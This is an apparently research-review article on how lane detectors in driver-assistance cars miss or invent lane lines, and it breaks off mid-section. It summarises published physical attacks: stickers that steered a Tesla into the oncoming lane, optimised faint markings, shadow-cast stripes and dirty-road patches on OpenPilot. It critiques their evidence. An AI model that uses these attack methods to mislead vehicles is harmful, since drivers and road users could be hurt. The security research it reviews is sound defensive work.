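# Robustness of lane detection to missing and fabricated road markings

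## How a driver-assistance camera finds lane lines and how it errs

Lane detection means finding the lines that separate traffic lanes in images from a forward-facing camera. Cars use it for automated lane centering, a driver-assistance feature that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane while the driver watches and stands ready to take over. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo sell models with this feature. The better systems find the lines with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers, called weights, that engineers fit to example images with the correct lines drawn in.

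When lane lines wear away or are covered by dirt or other cars, a driver-assistance system has to infer where the edge of the lane is from whatever else is in view. Roads also carry stripes that are not lane lines, and an attacker can add more. Experiments on a Tesla in 2019 suggested that training a network to cope with faded lines makes it easier to fool with false ones. Whether this trade-off is unavoidable depends on how a detector turns pixels into a reported line and on how researchers count its errors.

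### One frame, from lens to steering wheel

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the typical design of a lane-centering system at the time and work with OpenPilot, an open-source system that people run in ordinary cars. The software first crops the camera frame to the road ahead. From this crop, a neural network produces candidate lines, usually more than there are on the road, and gives each a confidence score. The software keeps the candidates that score above a set value, the decision threshold, and drops the rest.

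The choice of threshold is partly a matter of convention. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) keeps a line if the network's score for its existence exceeds 0.5, and *PolyLaneNet* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) uses the same threshold. In *CLRerNet*, Honda and Uchida (2023) found the usual accuracy measure "utterly sensitive" to this choice and picked 0.39 for their baseline by trying values on held-out parts of the training data.

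They also tested how much detection depends on the scores. They took an existing detector, left every candidate line where it was, and replaced each score with the candidate's true overlap with the nearest correct line. The detector's F1 score (a combined measure of errors, defined below) rose from 80.86 to 98.47 percent. Correcting the candidates' starting points and angles instead raised it only to 89.91 percent. The right lines were therefore nearly always among the candidates already, but the detector was bad at identifying them. No working system has access to the true overlap, so 98.47 percent is an upper limit on what better scoring could achieve. Still, for this detector, deciding whether a line was there was harder than locating it.

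The software then turns the surviving lines into curves. In Pan and colleagues' procedure, it finds the most probable position of each line at every twentieth row of the image and joins these positions with a smooth curve, which also bridges small gaps in the paint. For steering, the software must convert the curve's position in the image to a position on the road. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard projection, which uses the camera's position and lens data and assumes flat ground. On a slope, this projection makes parallel lines converge or diverge, even if the detector found them perfectly. Some newer networks therefore predict the lines directly in three dimensions.

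Lane lines change little from one frame to the next, so many systems use a recurrent network, which carries over information from earlier frames. This steadies the output when paint disappears for a moment. Presumably it also makes the system keep reporting a false line for a while after the stripe that caused it has left the picture.

In the last step, steering, the software plans a path midway between the left and right lines, and a control loop computes the steering angle that best follows it. The wheel can turn only at a limited rate, which was 0.25 degrees per 10 milliseconds in the setup of Sato and colleagues. At that rate, one badly wrong frame could turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived, and could move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. An error therefore has to last over many frames to matter. As the car moves,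 each wrong correction changes what the camera sees next.

Testing a detector on single pictures misses all this, so some researchers run closed-loop tests, where the detector's output steers a real or simulated car and they measure the car's path. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) connects four types of detector to OpenPilot's steering controller in this way. It counts an attack on a highway as successful if, within 2.5 seconds (the average time a driver needs to react), the attack moves the car more than 0.735 metres from the path it would otherwise have taken.

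### Five families of detector

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort lane detectors into five families in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*. The difference that matters for worn and false lines is whether a detector judges each spot from the paint there alone or also from the wider scene.

Segmentation detectors label every pixel as lane line or background. Ordinarily, each label depends on a limited patch of image around the pixel. Pan and colleagues added layers that pass information from row to row and column to column across the whole image, which raised F1 on their test set from 63.2 to 71.6 percent. When they let information travel only to the neighbouring row or column, F1 fell back to 65.2 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from distant parts of the scene. By contrast, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) found in *Model-Agnostic Defense for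 Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* that when they placed disruptive patches in the input of LaneNet, a segmentation detector without such layers, the damage stayed close to the patch.

**Keypoint** detectors find scattered points on the lines and then group them. *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that estimates the probability that each location lies on a line, using neighbouring points on the same line. It also predicts the offset from each point to the start of its line, and groups points that lead to the same start. Older keypoint detectors linked each point to its neighbour, so one wrong link caused errors in the rest of the line. One such detector, which relied on local detail, did poorly on obscure lines, according to He and colleagues. *GFSR* (2026) reports that keypoint detectors still have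 trouble grouping points.

**Anchor** detectors start with a set of straight lines at fixed positions and angles, score each one, and bend the high-scoring ones to fit the lane lines. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) uses 1,000 of these anchors. Its network collects the image features under each anchor. Those features may be too little evidence when a car hides the line, so the network adds a weighted mix of the features under all the other anchors. Several anchors tend to match the same line, so a clean-up step removes near-duplicates that would otherwise count as false lines.

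**Row-wise** detectors divide the image into rows and each row into cells. For each possible line, the network picks one cell per row, or an extra cell that means "no line here". In *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection*, Qin, Wang and Li (2020) use features of the whole image to make the choice in each row. They reason that if a car covers a line, the other lines, the shape of the road and even the direction of the cars still show where it must be. Their training also penalises jumps and kinks between rows, which biases the network towards smooth, mostly straight lines.

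**Parametric** detectors output the coefficients of a curve. PolyLaneNet computes a few numbers per line directly from the image, so no part of the curve depends only on the paint there. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Lane Shape Prediction with Transformers*, make all lines in an image share four of their shape parameters, so a well-painted line on the left partly determines the shape of an invisible one on the right. But as Honda and Uchida point out, an error in one parameter distorts the whole line.

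Lane detectors increasingly use context. Of the 32 detectors compared by He and colleagues, 25 have a component for it, including every one from 2022 on. The survey lists these components under "Solution for obscure Lanes", a purpose that covers missing or hard-to-see markings but not fabricated ones. Context might also help a detector reject false lines, since a stripe that cuts across the road doesn't fit its surroundings. But it might instead lead the detector to complete a few painted fragments into a convincing line. The designs alone are not enough to determine which effect context has.

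### Paint and boundary

A *lane marking* is the paint or other material on the road that shows the edge of a lane. The *lane boundary* is the actual edge, which remains even after the paint has gone. Researchers often use "lane" for either, but the difference shows in the training data. For CULane, a widely used dataset of 133,235 frames from drives in Beijing, Pan and colleagues labeled lines that were hidden by cars or worn away if the context showed where they ran. They left out lines on the far side of a barrier, even when the paint was clear. Their labels therefore describe boundaries, up to four per frame, and a network trained on them learns to report lines where no paint is visible.

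A *missing marking* is worn, covered, hidden or deliberately erased, but the lane boundary it marked has not moved. A *fabricated marking* is anything an attacker places or projects on the road so that a detector reports a lane line that does not exist.

In the detector's output, a *missed line* is a real boundary that the detector does not report (a false negative), and a *false line* is a reported line where there is no boundary (a false positive), whatever the cause. A missing marking does not always produce a missed line, because the network may fill it in, and a fabricated marking does not always produce a false line. Many false lines also occur without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues study shadows, reflections and tire marks that look enough like lane lines to mislead a detector.

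### How one score hides two kinds of error

To count errors, researchers need a rule for when a reported line matches a real one. The CULane rule draws both as strips 30 pixels wide, in an image 1,640 pixels across, and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. The strict version requires a ratio above 0.5, which for an upright line means an offset of less than 10 pixels. TuSimple, a set of daytime pictures from American highways, instead requires at least 85 percent of a line's points to lie within 20 pixels of the real line. The PolyLaneNet paper criticises that rule as too tolerant of local errors.

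When the detector reports a line in the wrong place, the line doesn't match the real boundary, so it counts as a false line and the boundary counts as a missed one. An attack that bends the detected line can therefore raise both counts without hiding any paint.

Write TP for the number of correct lines, FP for false lines and FN for missed lines. *Precision* is the share of reported lines that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real boundaries that the detector found:

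$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In the last form, FP and FN appear only as a sum, so F1 penalizes a false line and a missed line equally. Suppose three frames contain 12 real lane lines. Detector A reports 9 lines, all correct. Detector B reports 16 lines, all 12 real ones and 4 that do not exist.

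| Detector | Correct lines | False lines | Missed lines | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A benchmark that ranks lane-detection systems by F1 score ranks systems A and B equally, even though A fails where the paint is faint and B steers by lines that do not exist.

Real detectors differ in this way too. On TuSimple, Liu and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy for the segmentation detector of Pan and colleagues (96.53 percent) and their own curve-based detector (96.18 percent). But the segmentation detector has a false-line rate of 6.2 percent and a missed-line rate of 1.8 percent, while the curve-based detector has rates of 2.9 and 3.4 percent. It is useful to have the two errors measured separately, but these measurements come from ordinary roads, where nobody had erased or added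 markings. The differences in error rates may also have little to do with the detectors' designs. Lowering a detector's threshold makes it report more lines, which generally reduces missed lines but increases false ones. The ROC curve shows the pairs of error rates a detector can reach by changing its threshold. A training method that only moves a detector along this curve does not make it more robust overall.

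### Attackers, and training against them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, sometimes imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. The main defence that changes the network itself is adversarial training. Ordinary training, as Zhang and colleagues write it for lane detection, looks for the weights with the smallest average error, or in slightly simplified notation:

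$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ the correct lines for it, and the pair comes from the training set $D$. The detector is $f$, with weights $\theta$, and $f_\theta(x)$ is its output. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output departs from the correct lines. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training set, and $\min_\theta$ for the search for the weights that make that average smallest. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

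$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each picture, $\max$ selects the change in $S$ that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. Finding the worst case is usually impractical, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They repeatedly nudge the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the change back into $S$ whenever it falls outside. They have to do this throughout training, and Xu and colleagues give the computation needed to retrain a large network as a reason to look for other defences.

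What the network learns depends on which changes $S$ contains. If $S$ contains erasures, some lines in the label $y$ have no paint in the picture, so training pushes the network to report lines without paint. If $S$ contains added stripes, some paint in the picture matches no line in the label, so training pushes the network to ignore paint. The label stays the same in both cases because the boundary has not moved. The formula allows $S$ to contain both kinds of change, but that doesn't guarantee that a network can learn to handle both.

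In attack research, the choice of $S$ is part of the *threat model*, the description of what the attacker knows and controls. Sato and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge but much less control. The attacker buys or rents the same car model, reverse-engineers its software and drives the target road in advance to record what the camera sees. The attacker may then lay a patch on the road with a grey pattern that resembles dirt, but the patch must reproduce any real lane line it covers, unchanged, and the pattern must be darker than the lines.

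Xu and colleagues consider two attackers. One can change every pixel of the image by up to 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3 percent), and the other can change the pixels inside a square patch without limit. The first is a digital attacker with access to the camera's output or a filter over its lens. The second is closer to someone on the road with a printed sheet, about three feet by three at its nearest, but the attack is simulated and the patch exists only in the image.

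The proposed defence is lane verification, a separate step that accepts or rejects each line the detector reports. A nonadaptive attacker targets only the detector, while an adaptive attacker also knows about the verification step and shapes the false line to pass both. Results against nonadaptive attacks alone therefore tend to make a defence look stronger than it is.

Most missing markings result from wear and traffic, which don't target the worst case for a particular network. A test on worn roads is therefore milder than a test against an optimised patch, and a detector's success on worn roads doesn't show how it would perform if someone removed paint with the same care used to optimise a patch. Any comparison of robustness to missing and fabricated markings needs to specify the kind of erasure and the kind of fabrication.

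To test whether a new training regime can reduce both missed lines on roads with erased markings and false lines on roads with fabricated ones, engineers could train the same detector design twice, once in the ordinary way and once under the new regime. They would set both decision thresholds by the same rule and count the two kinds of error separately.

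## The Tesla experiments that suggested a trade-off

The idea of such a trade-off grew out of *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, examined a Tesla Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. The researchers found it hard to make Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, lose a real lane line but easy to make it follow one that wasn't there. A peer-reviewed follow-up in 2021, by some of the same people, studied only how to create false lines, but in much more depth.

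### Access to the network's output

The lab already knew how to take over the computer that runs Autopilot, so the researchers could replace the camera's image with their own just before it reached the neural network and record the output. Tesla had compiled parts of its networks from private code, so they treated the lane detector as a black box, which they could query but not inspect. That ruled out projected gradient descent, which requires the network's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the error. An attacker would need this access only to prepare the attack, and could do so on another car of the same model as the victim's.

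Tesla used one large network for most of its vision tasks, with a separate output for each. The lane output was a grid of 640 by 416 numbers, which were higher where the network assigned a higher probability to a lane line. After adding blank rows to the top and bottom of the grid and doubling its size, the researchers could lay it over the 1,280 by 960 pixel camera frame and see where on the road each line ran.

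Before the car steers, the software blurs and masks the grid, finds lines in it, turns them into curves, discards those it classes as false positives and determines the type of each remaining line. It also keeps a history of lines from earlier frames. Autopilot therefore already had some check against false lines, although the lab doesn't explain the criteria. The grid that the researchers read appears to come from before this check. A strong response there means that the network's output favoured a line, but only the car's display or movement can show whether the software kept it.

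### Removing a real line

The researchers excluded covering the line or disturbing the camera. They write that both are well known to stop lane recognition, and they didn't count this as a flaw in the algorithm. They wanted changes to the road that would disable lane recognition without a driver noticing.

The researchers started with frames from the car's camera and used several search algorithms to alter the pixels on and around the left lane line. They were looking for an image that stayed close to the original but produced no line in the output. Strong noise on the line made it disappear from the output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches around the line also removed it, and the researchers copied that arrangement onto a real road, where the car's central display showed only the right lane line. The patches were the smallest change they had got to work, and they thought a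 driver would notice them.

They concluded that Autopilot's lane recognition had "good robustness" in ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain, snow or dust, but their test was narrower than this conclusion. From their description, the patches seem to have lain around the line and left its paint in view. The experiment therefore measured how much clutter it takes to hide a visible line, not whether the detector can find a lane boundary whose paint has worn away. Their remark about covered lines suggests they expected the detector to fail once no paint was left.

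### Creating a line that wasn't there

Next the lab tried to make the network detect a fake lane. The researchers painted three small, inconspicuous squares on the ground in a camera frame, and the network detected a lane line there with high confidence. They don't mention searching for the best squares.

For the road test, the researchers chose a junction, where lane lines stop and resume on the far side. They put a few small stickers on the ground and let the car cross in Autosteer, Autopilot's steering mode. The software treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right. Halfway across, it mistook the real left-hand line of the road ahead for the right-hand one, and the car drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

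The stickers directly caused only the first error, a false line on a stretch without paint. Following that line moved the car far enough that the software assigned a real line to the wrong side of the lane. The software may well have located the real line correctly, in which case a benchmark that counts false and missed lines would have marked the detection as correct, even though it kept the car in the wrong lane.

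*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* also notes that the stickers lay where the road had no lane line of its own, and it rates drawn lines as less effective than an optimised patch but easier to put down. The junction test shows that stickers can be detected as a lane line where there are no other lines, but the lab didn't test whether they would override clear lane lines on an ordinary stretch of road.

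### The conjecture about training

Tencent Keen Security Lab devotes one sentence to why the detector resisted the removal of lines so well. It suspects that Tesla had added many abnormal lanes, broken or occluded, to the training set, which the researchers had not seen. They then ask whether a detector this good at recognising lanes might also mistake inconspicuous marks on the ground for a lane.

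The trade-off is therefore their reason for trying the second attack, but they don't claim it as a result. Their claim about lane detection is that they misled the car with minor changes to the road.

The lab had only asked whether handling imperfect lines well made Autopilot easier to mislead, but some press coverage presented this conjecture as a cause. The news site Futurism wrote that the attack was possible because Tesla's engineers had designed Autopilot to register crumbled or faded markings. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* used "presumably" when describing the training data, but reported that Autopilot's strength with imperfect lines "is said to" make it more sensitive to misinformation.

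### A systematic search for false lines

Jing, Tang and colleagues followed up on the 2019 experiment in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a 2021 USENIX Security paper. Five of the eight authors belonged to Keen Security Lab, and the team used the same car model with the same software version, so the paper extends the earlier work but isn't an independent replication.

The car has three front cameras, and the researchers first had to find out which one the lane detector used. They parked in front of an obvious lane line and covered the cameras in different combinations. The line appeared in the output only when the main camera was uncovered.

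They then described each fabricated marking by eight numbers, which set its size, position, brightness and angle, the number of marks and the spacing between them. The distances were in real-world units, so that a marking from the computer could later go onto a road. For each candidate, a program projected the marking into a camera frame, brightened the pixels it covered and passed the frame to Tesla's network. The candidate's score was

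$$S(x)=\frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)}$$

where $x$ stands for the eight numbers. $V_{\text{lane}}$, the visibility of the false line, is the sum of the network's output values along that line. $V_{\text{perturb}}$, the visibility of the marking, is the brightness added to the picture, summed over all the pixels of the marking. A marking that produces no false line scores zero.

The denominator only approximates what a driver would notice. It treats a large faint mark and a small bright one as equally visible if they add the same total brightness, and the paper reports no test with people. A ratio can also be high because the marking is very faint rather than because the line is very strong, so the score is good for ranking markings but doesn't measure how firmly the car would follow the line.

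Without the network's weights, the researchers had to search by trial. They compared five algorithms over 30 rounds, with 30 candidates each:

- In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves partly towards the best marking it has found itself and partly towards the best that any candidate has found.
- Beetle antennae search compares two opposite directions and moves towards the better one, and its candidates share nothing.
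- Beetle swarm optimisation blends these two rules.
- The artificial bee colony sends candidates to random spots near promising markings and abandons a marking when several attempts bring no improvement.
- Simulated annealing also moves at random, and sometimes accepts a worse marking so as not to get stuck.

All five methods found markings that produced false lines. The two swarm methods scored higher than the rest, both for their single best marking and for the average of their top ten. Particle swarm optimisation came first. The bee colony settled faster, but on much lower scores. The researchers also tried starting with a large marking and adjusting one dimension after another. This took 1,262 queries to the network to reach a score of 369, whereas the particle swarm reached 450 in 87 queries.

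They then varied the number and angle of the marks on a single picture, and all 70 combinations produced a false line. The angle mattered more than the number of marks, which made little difference. The average score for false lines on the left fell from 466 when the marks ran straight ahead to 268 at the largest angle tested. False lines on the right had lower averages at every angle, and the paper doesn't explain why.

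The search also succeeded on all five scenes they tried. Before the change, none of these pictures had produced a lane line on the relevant side.

| Scene | Score of the best marking |
|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground, no other objects in view | 579 |
| Clean, bright ground, other objects in view | 177 |
| Clean, dark ground, other objects in view | 315 |
| Underground garage with clean, dark ground, no other objects in view | 563 |
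| Dirty, bright ground, other objects in view | 108 |

The two highest scores come from the two scenes without other objects. Jing and colleagues attribute these scores to clean ground, but they also describe the ground as clean in the second and third scenes, which scored lower (though the paper elsewhere calls the second one dirty). The absence of other objects therefore fits their descriptions better. Perhaps the surroundings influence how readily the network accepts a faint stripe as a line. That would matter a great deal for the question of a trade-off, but five pictures are far too few to tell.

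The most effective fake markings were long, thin and only slightly brighter than the ground, much like a lane line that has almost worn away. This resemblance supports the trade-off better than anything in the 2019 experiment because it suggests a reason for it. A detector that picks up the last traces of a real line may have little to distinguish them from a newly laid thin stripe.

### From the picture to the road

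For the road tests, the researchers laid white stickers in the shapes the search had found. They then drove towards the stickers and recorded 60 frames of the network's output on each approach. The false line appeared with one sticker and with two, in daylight and in the dark, and was weaker when the stickers lay at an angle. The paper plots the strength of the false line frame by frame, but doesn't report the share of frames or approaches in which the software would have accepted the line.

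The stickers also had far stronger contrast than the faint stripes that had scored best in the search, because the researchers couldn't control brightness precisely outdoors and used plain white. They still describe the stickers as very hard for a driver to notice, but this is their own judgment from the driver's seat, much like the 2019 judgment that the patches for removing a line were too conspicuous.

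The last test took the car through a crossroads in Autosteer at a little over 40 kilometres per hour, with nobody touching the controls. Just before the crossing, the software still correctly placed the road's centre line on the car's left. Then it detected the stickers as a line, and the car swerved along it. On the far side, the software mistook the centre line for the right-hand edge of the lane, and the car continued in the lane for oncoming traffic, 5.1 metres from where it should have been. The paper documents this one run and does not report the number of attempts.

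Even a single run is valuable, because a strong effect on one component doesn't always change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70 percent of the time could still fail to change the behaviour of a complete driving system. In both Tesla studies, the false line got past Autopilot's own filter and changed the car's steering.

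Jing and colleagues blame the detector's "over-sensitivity". They think the algorithm can recognise lanes but responds so readily that unobtrusive stickers are enough to mislead it. The simplicity of the markings supports this view. They were uniform stripes rather than the intricate noise patterns that fool many networks, and the three squares of 2019 were simpler still.

But over-sensitivity normally means a detector reports too much in general, and the paper doesn't measure how often this one reported false lines on ordinary roads or how many real lines it missed. Without those two rates, we can't tell whether Tesla had set the decision threshold too low, which would show up in everyday driving, or whether the search had found rare weak spots in an otherwise well-balanced detector, which would show up mostly under attack.

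### Tesla's reply

Tesla responded to the 2019 findings before publication, and Tencent Keen Security Lab included the response in its announcement. Tesla pointed out that the researchers had altered the road around the car, and called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should be prepared to do so. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes a further part of the response, in which Tesla said that the report didn't qualify for a reward under its bug bounty programme but had taken extraordinary effort and skill. South China Morning Post's *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws* reports that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual", and notes that Tencent owned shares in Tesla.

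In its reply, Tesla did not dispute that the stickers produced a false line, and it did not address the guess about training data. The software fixes it listed there were for a separate finding, the remote control of the steering. When Jing and colleagues sent Tesla their own results, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

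Tesla's defence depends on how much time the driver has. Jing and colleagues say that at 40 kilometres per hour the car takes only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres off course, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds they cite for a driver's reaction to an unexpected event. They don't explain where the 0.918 seconds come from. To move that far in that time, a car that starts out driving straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 metres per second squared, which is more than that of gravity and beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The figure does match a car already travelling at 30 degrees to the road, so it probably leaves out the time needed to turn.

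If the car instead swerved hard, at half the acceleration of gravity, it would travel the 5.1 metres in about 1.4 seconds and would already be 3.5 to 4.5 metres off course when the driver reacted. The driver would then take over too late to keep the car in its lane, as the researchers argue. A gentler swerve would leave more time, and the paper gives no measured time for its own test, so the dispute with Tesla remains open on this point.

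### Did training on broken lines cause the false ones?

In the runs that the researchers describe, small marks on the ground could make this car's software detect a false line, and at a junction without lane lines they could lead the car into the opposing lane. The 2019 team also failed to hide a visible line discreetly. Broken lines in the training set might explain both results, but this is a guess, because neither study varied whether the training set included them. The researchers had only one trained network and didn't know which pictures Tesla had used. They had no second version, trained without broken lines, which might have been less likely to detect stickers as a line and more likely to miss a real line that had been altered.

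Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Many ordinary lane lines are dashed, so any detector must learn to join separate pieces of paint into one line, even if it has never trained on damaged lines. Three squares in a row may have resembled a dashed line. Tesla may also have chosen a low decision threshold, which could explain both results without any change to the training data. Or the training set may have contained too few stripes that look like lane lines but aren't. In that case, adding such examples would fix the problem without removing the broken lines.

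The car's behaviour at the junction also had causes outside the lane-detection network. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the steering relied only on the detected lines, and suggested that a car able to recognise an opposing lane could have ignored the false line.

The contrast between the two attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tasks and the effort put into them differed. To hide a line, the researchers had to suppress the network's response to visible paint along enough of its length for the software to drop it. To create one, they needed a response at only a few spots on bare ground, and the later steps that fit curves and use earlier frames may have helped to complete the line. Creating a line could therefore be easier with almost any detector, whatever its training. In 2019 the team used several search algorithms to remove a line and apparently none to create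 one, which makes the ease of creating one more striking. By 2021, however, the false-line attack had a tuned optimiser and an explicit measure of visibility, while removal had neither. Jing and colleagues' conference slides list "erasing the existing lane" as future work.

Their score could be adapted to compare the two attacks by dividing the loss of response along a real line by the visibility of the marks that caused it. Both attacks would need to use the same number of queries and the same stretches of road. The comparison would show whether it was easier to make this detector miss a real line or detect a fake one, but not why.

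Jing and colleagues seem to think the weakness can be fixed. They propose several defences, including adding pictures with fabricated markings to the training data so that the network learns to tell them from real lines, but they didn't train such a network. Because the markings that fooled the original network looked so much like worn paint, an obvious check would be how many worn lines the retrained network misses.

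## Other attacks that add, hide or bend lane lines

As with Tesla's system, false lines are easy to create in other systems. Researchers have done much less to test whether real lines are also hard to hide in them. Most attacks on lane detectors add or bend lines. The clearest attempt to suppress a real road edge was a 2025 attack on networks that draw maps. It succeeded easily, but by making the network report a false edge in place of the real one.

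Xu and colleagues suggest that attackers would rather add a line than hide one because a system that can't find any lane lines causes alarm, whereas a false line creates "a false sense of normalcy". This preference, more than the difficulty of hiding lines, may explain why few attacks hide them.

### Lines made of light

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* reports that in 2020, Nassi and colleagues misled a Tesla Model S at night by projecting lane lines onto the road from a drone. A pattern of brightness was enough to mislead the car, since projected light adds no paint or texture to the road.

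*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) does something similar by day. An object beside the road casts a shadow with gaps in it, and the sunlight in the gaps forms bright stripes on the asphalt. The researchers blame shadow removal, a step that some systems apply to the image before looking for lines. In simplified form, they describe the brightness of a shaded spot as

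$$I_{\text{shadow}} = A \times L \times R$$

where $L$ is the light that would fall there without the shadow, $R$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, and $A$ is the fraction of light that the shadow lets through. Shadow removal estimates $A$ and undoes its effect, so that a lane line in the shade becomes visible again. Its purpose is to reduce missed lines. But according to the paper, it tends to leave bright areas inside a shadow as they are, and the detector then takes them for paint.

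That would be a trade-off between missed and false lines that has nothing to do with training. The paper doesn't establish it, though, because it doesn't compare the same detector with and without shadow removal. The formula even implies that shadow removal should prevent the false line. In a sunlit gap $A$ is 1, and the asphalt there reflects the same fraction of light as the asphalt around it, so perfect shadow removal would make the two equally bright and the stripe would disappear. If shadow removal contributes to the attack at all, it must do so by working badly, and a detector without it might report the same stripe.

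The researchers first tested three detectors on altered pictures: Honda and Uchida's CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. A program brightened a stripe of road in each picture, and a search algorithm looked for the stripes that misled the most detectors and overlapped most with the lines they reported. Long stripes about as wide as a lane line and nearly parallel to the real ones misled all three detectors. HybridNets was harder to mislead, and mostly reported stripes very close to the centre line or the curb.

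All of these pictures contained real lane lines, whereas the Tesla stickers lay where the road had none. False lines can therefore appear even next to well-painted real ones. Narrow stripes often failed when they were only slightly brighter than the road. Faint stripes did best in the search by Jing and colleagues, but their scoring method favored faintness.

### One false line was not enough

The researchers connected OpenPilot to CARLA, a driving simulator, and tried to make the car go straight instead of turning left, drift into oncoming traffic, or leave the road on the right. A single stripe failed in all three scenarios. The software reported it as a lane line but went back to the original lines or the curb as the car moved on. The car followed the false markings only when the researchers added a second stripe parallel to the first, enclosing a complete false lane. With the longest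 stripes tested, the attack succeeded in 93.33 percent of cases on average, which corresponds to 14 of the 15 combinations of scenario and speed.

The researchers repeated the head-on scenario on a model road 1.65 metres long, using a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot in ordinary cars. At first it detected both real lines. Then it mistook the right-hand stripe for a lane line, and further along it missed the real marking and used the left-hand stripe as well. An attack that adds lines can therefore also cause missed lines, even when the real paint is untouched. The first error came sooner with brighter stripes, after about 10 centimetres with the brightest light compared with 63.5 centimetres with the dimmest.

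Finally, they mounted the device in a Honda Civic on a closed site and used real sunlight to cast the stripes. The car followed the false lane into cardboard barriers. This confirms that the effect also occurs outdoors, but the paper describes only a single run. The lane was 1.6 metres wide, about half the width of an ordinary lane and narrower than the car.

These researchers showed videos to volunteers, whereas the Tesla teams judged for themselves whether a driver would notice their stickers. The volunteers failed to notice the attack in 80 percent of trials on a clear day and 85 percent on a wet road. In clear-day trials without an attack, they flagged nothing unusual 86 percent of the time. The car in the attack videos moved at less than three metres per second, so the volunteers had more time to look than a driver at normal speed would.

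The paper also tests some defences on pictures where the attack had already worked. Adding noise or blur had almost no effect. Extreme image compression removed 39 to 45 percent of the false lines, and tracking lines from frame to frame prevented 58.5 to 68.0 percent of them from being accepted. These figures count only false lines, and a filter that discards faint or short-lived stripes could also discard worn lane lines. The researchers also expect such strong compression to harm normal lane keeping.

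### Bending lines that stay in view

Sato and colleagues aimed to shift the lane lines that OpenPilot detected on roads where the real lines were clearly visible. Their dirty-road patch covers part of the lane with a grey pattern and must reproduce any lane line underneath it.

The researchers searched for the pattern that bends the reported lines most, and relied on the bent lines to change the steering. They would have preferred to search for the pattern that changes the steering angle most, but the software that turns lines into a steering angle contains steps that a gradient can't pass through, so they had no direct way to calculate how each pixel affects the steering.

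The second difficulty was that the attack changes the camera's view of the patch. Once a bent line has moved the car to the right, a pattern made for the original path may stop working. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict where each error would take it, then shifted the recorded camera frames to match, so they didn't need a new drive for every version of the patch.

The researchers tested the patch in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. They counted the attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which on a local road requires moving only 0.285 metres sideways. It succeeded at least 97.5 percent of the time and needed 0.903 seconds or less on average. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. For a test in a real car, the researchers injected a recording of the attack into the system instead of laying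 a patch on the road. The car struck dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking on.

This result weakens the idea that visible paint protects a detector. In 2019 the Tesla team needed strong noise or conspicuous patches to hide a visible line from the detector, but they worked without the network's weights. Sato and colleagues had full knowledge of OpenPilot and could move the lines it reported even though the real ones were visible. OpenPilot still reported a left and a right line, but in the wrong place, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could make it report none.

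### When the network expects a straight road

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, come closest to testing whether an attacker can hide a real road feature. They attacked networks that combine images from six cameras around the car into a map of road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Their main targets were the road edges, which may be curbs rather than paint, so the study applies to missing and false lane markings only by analogy.

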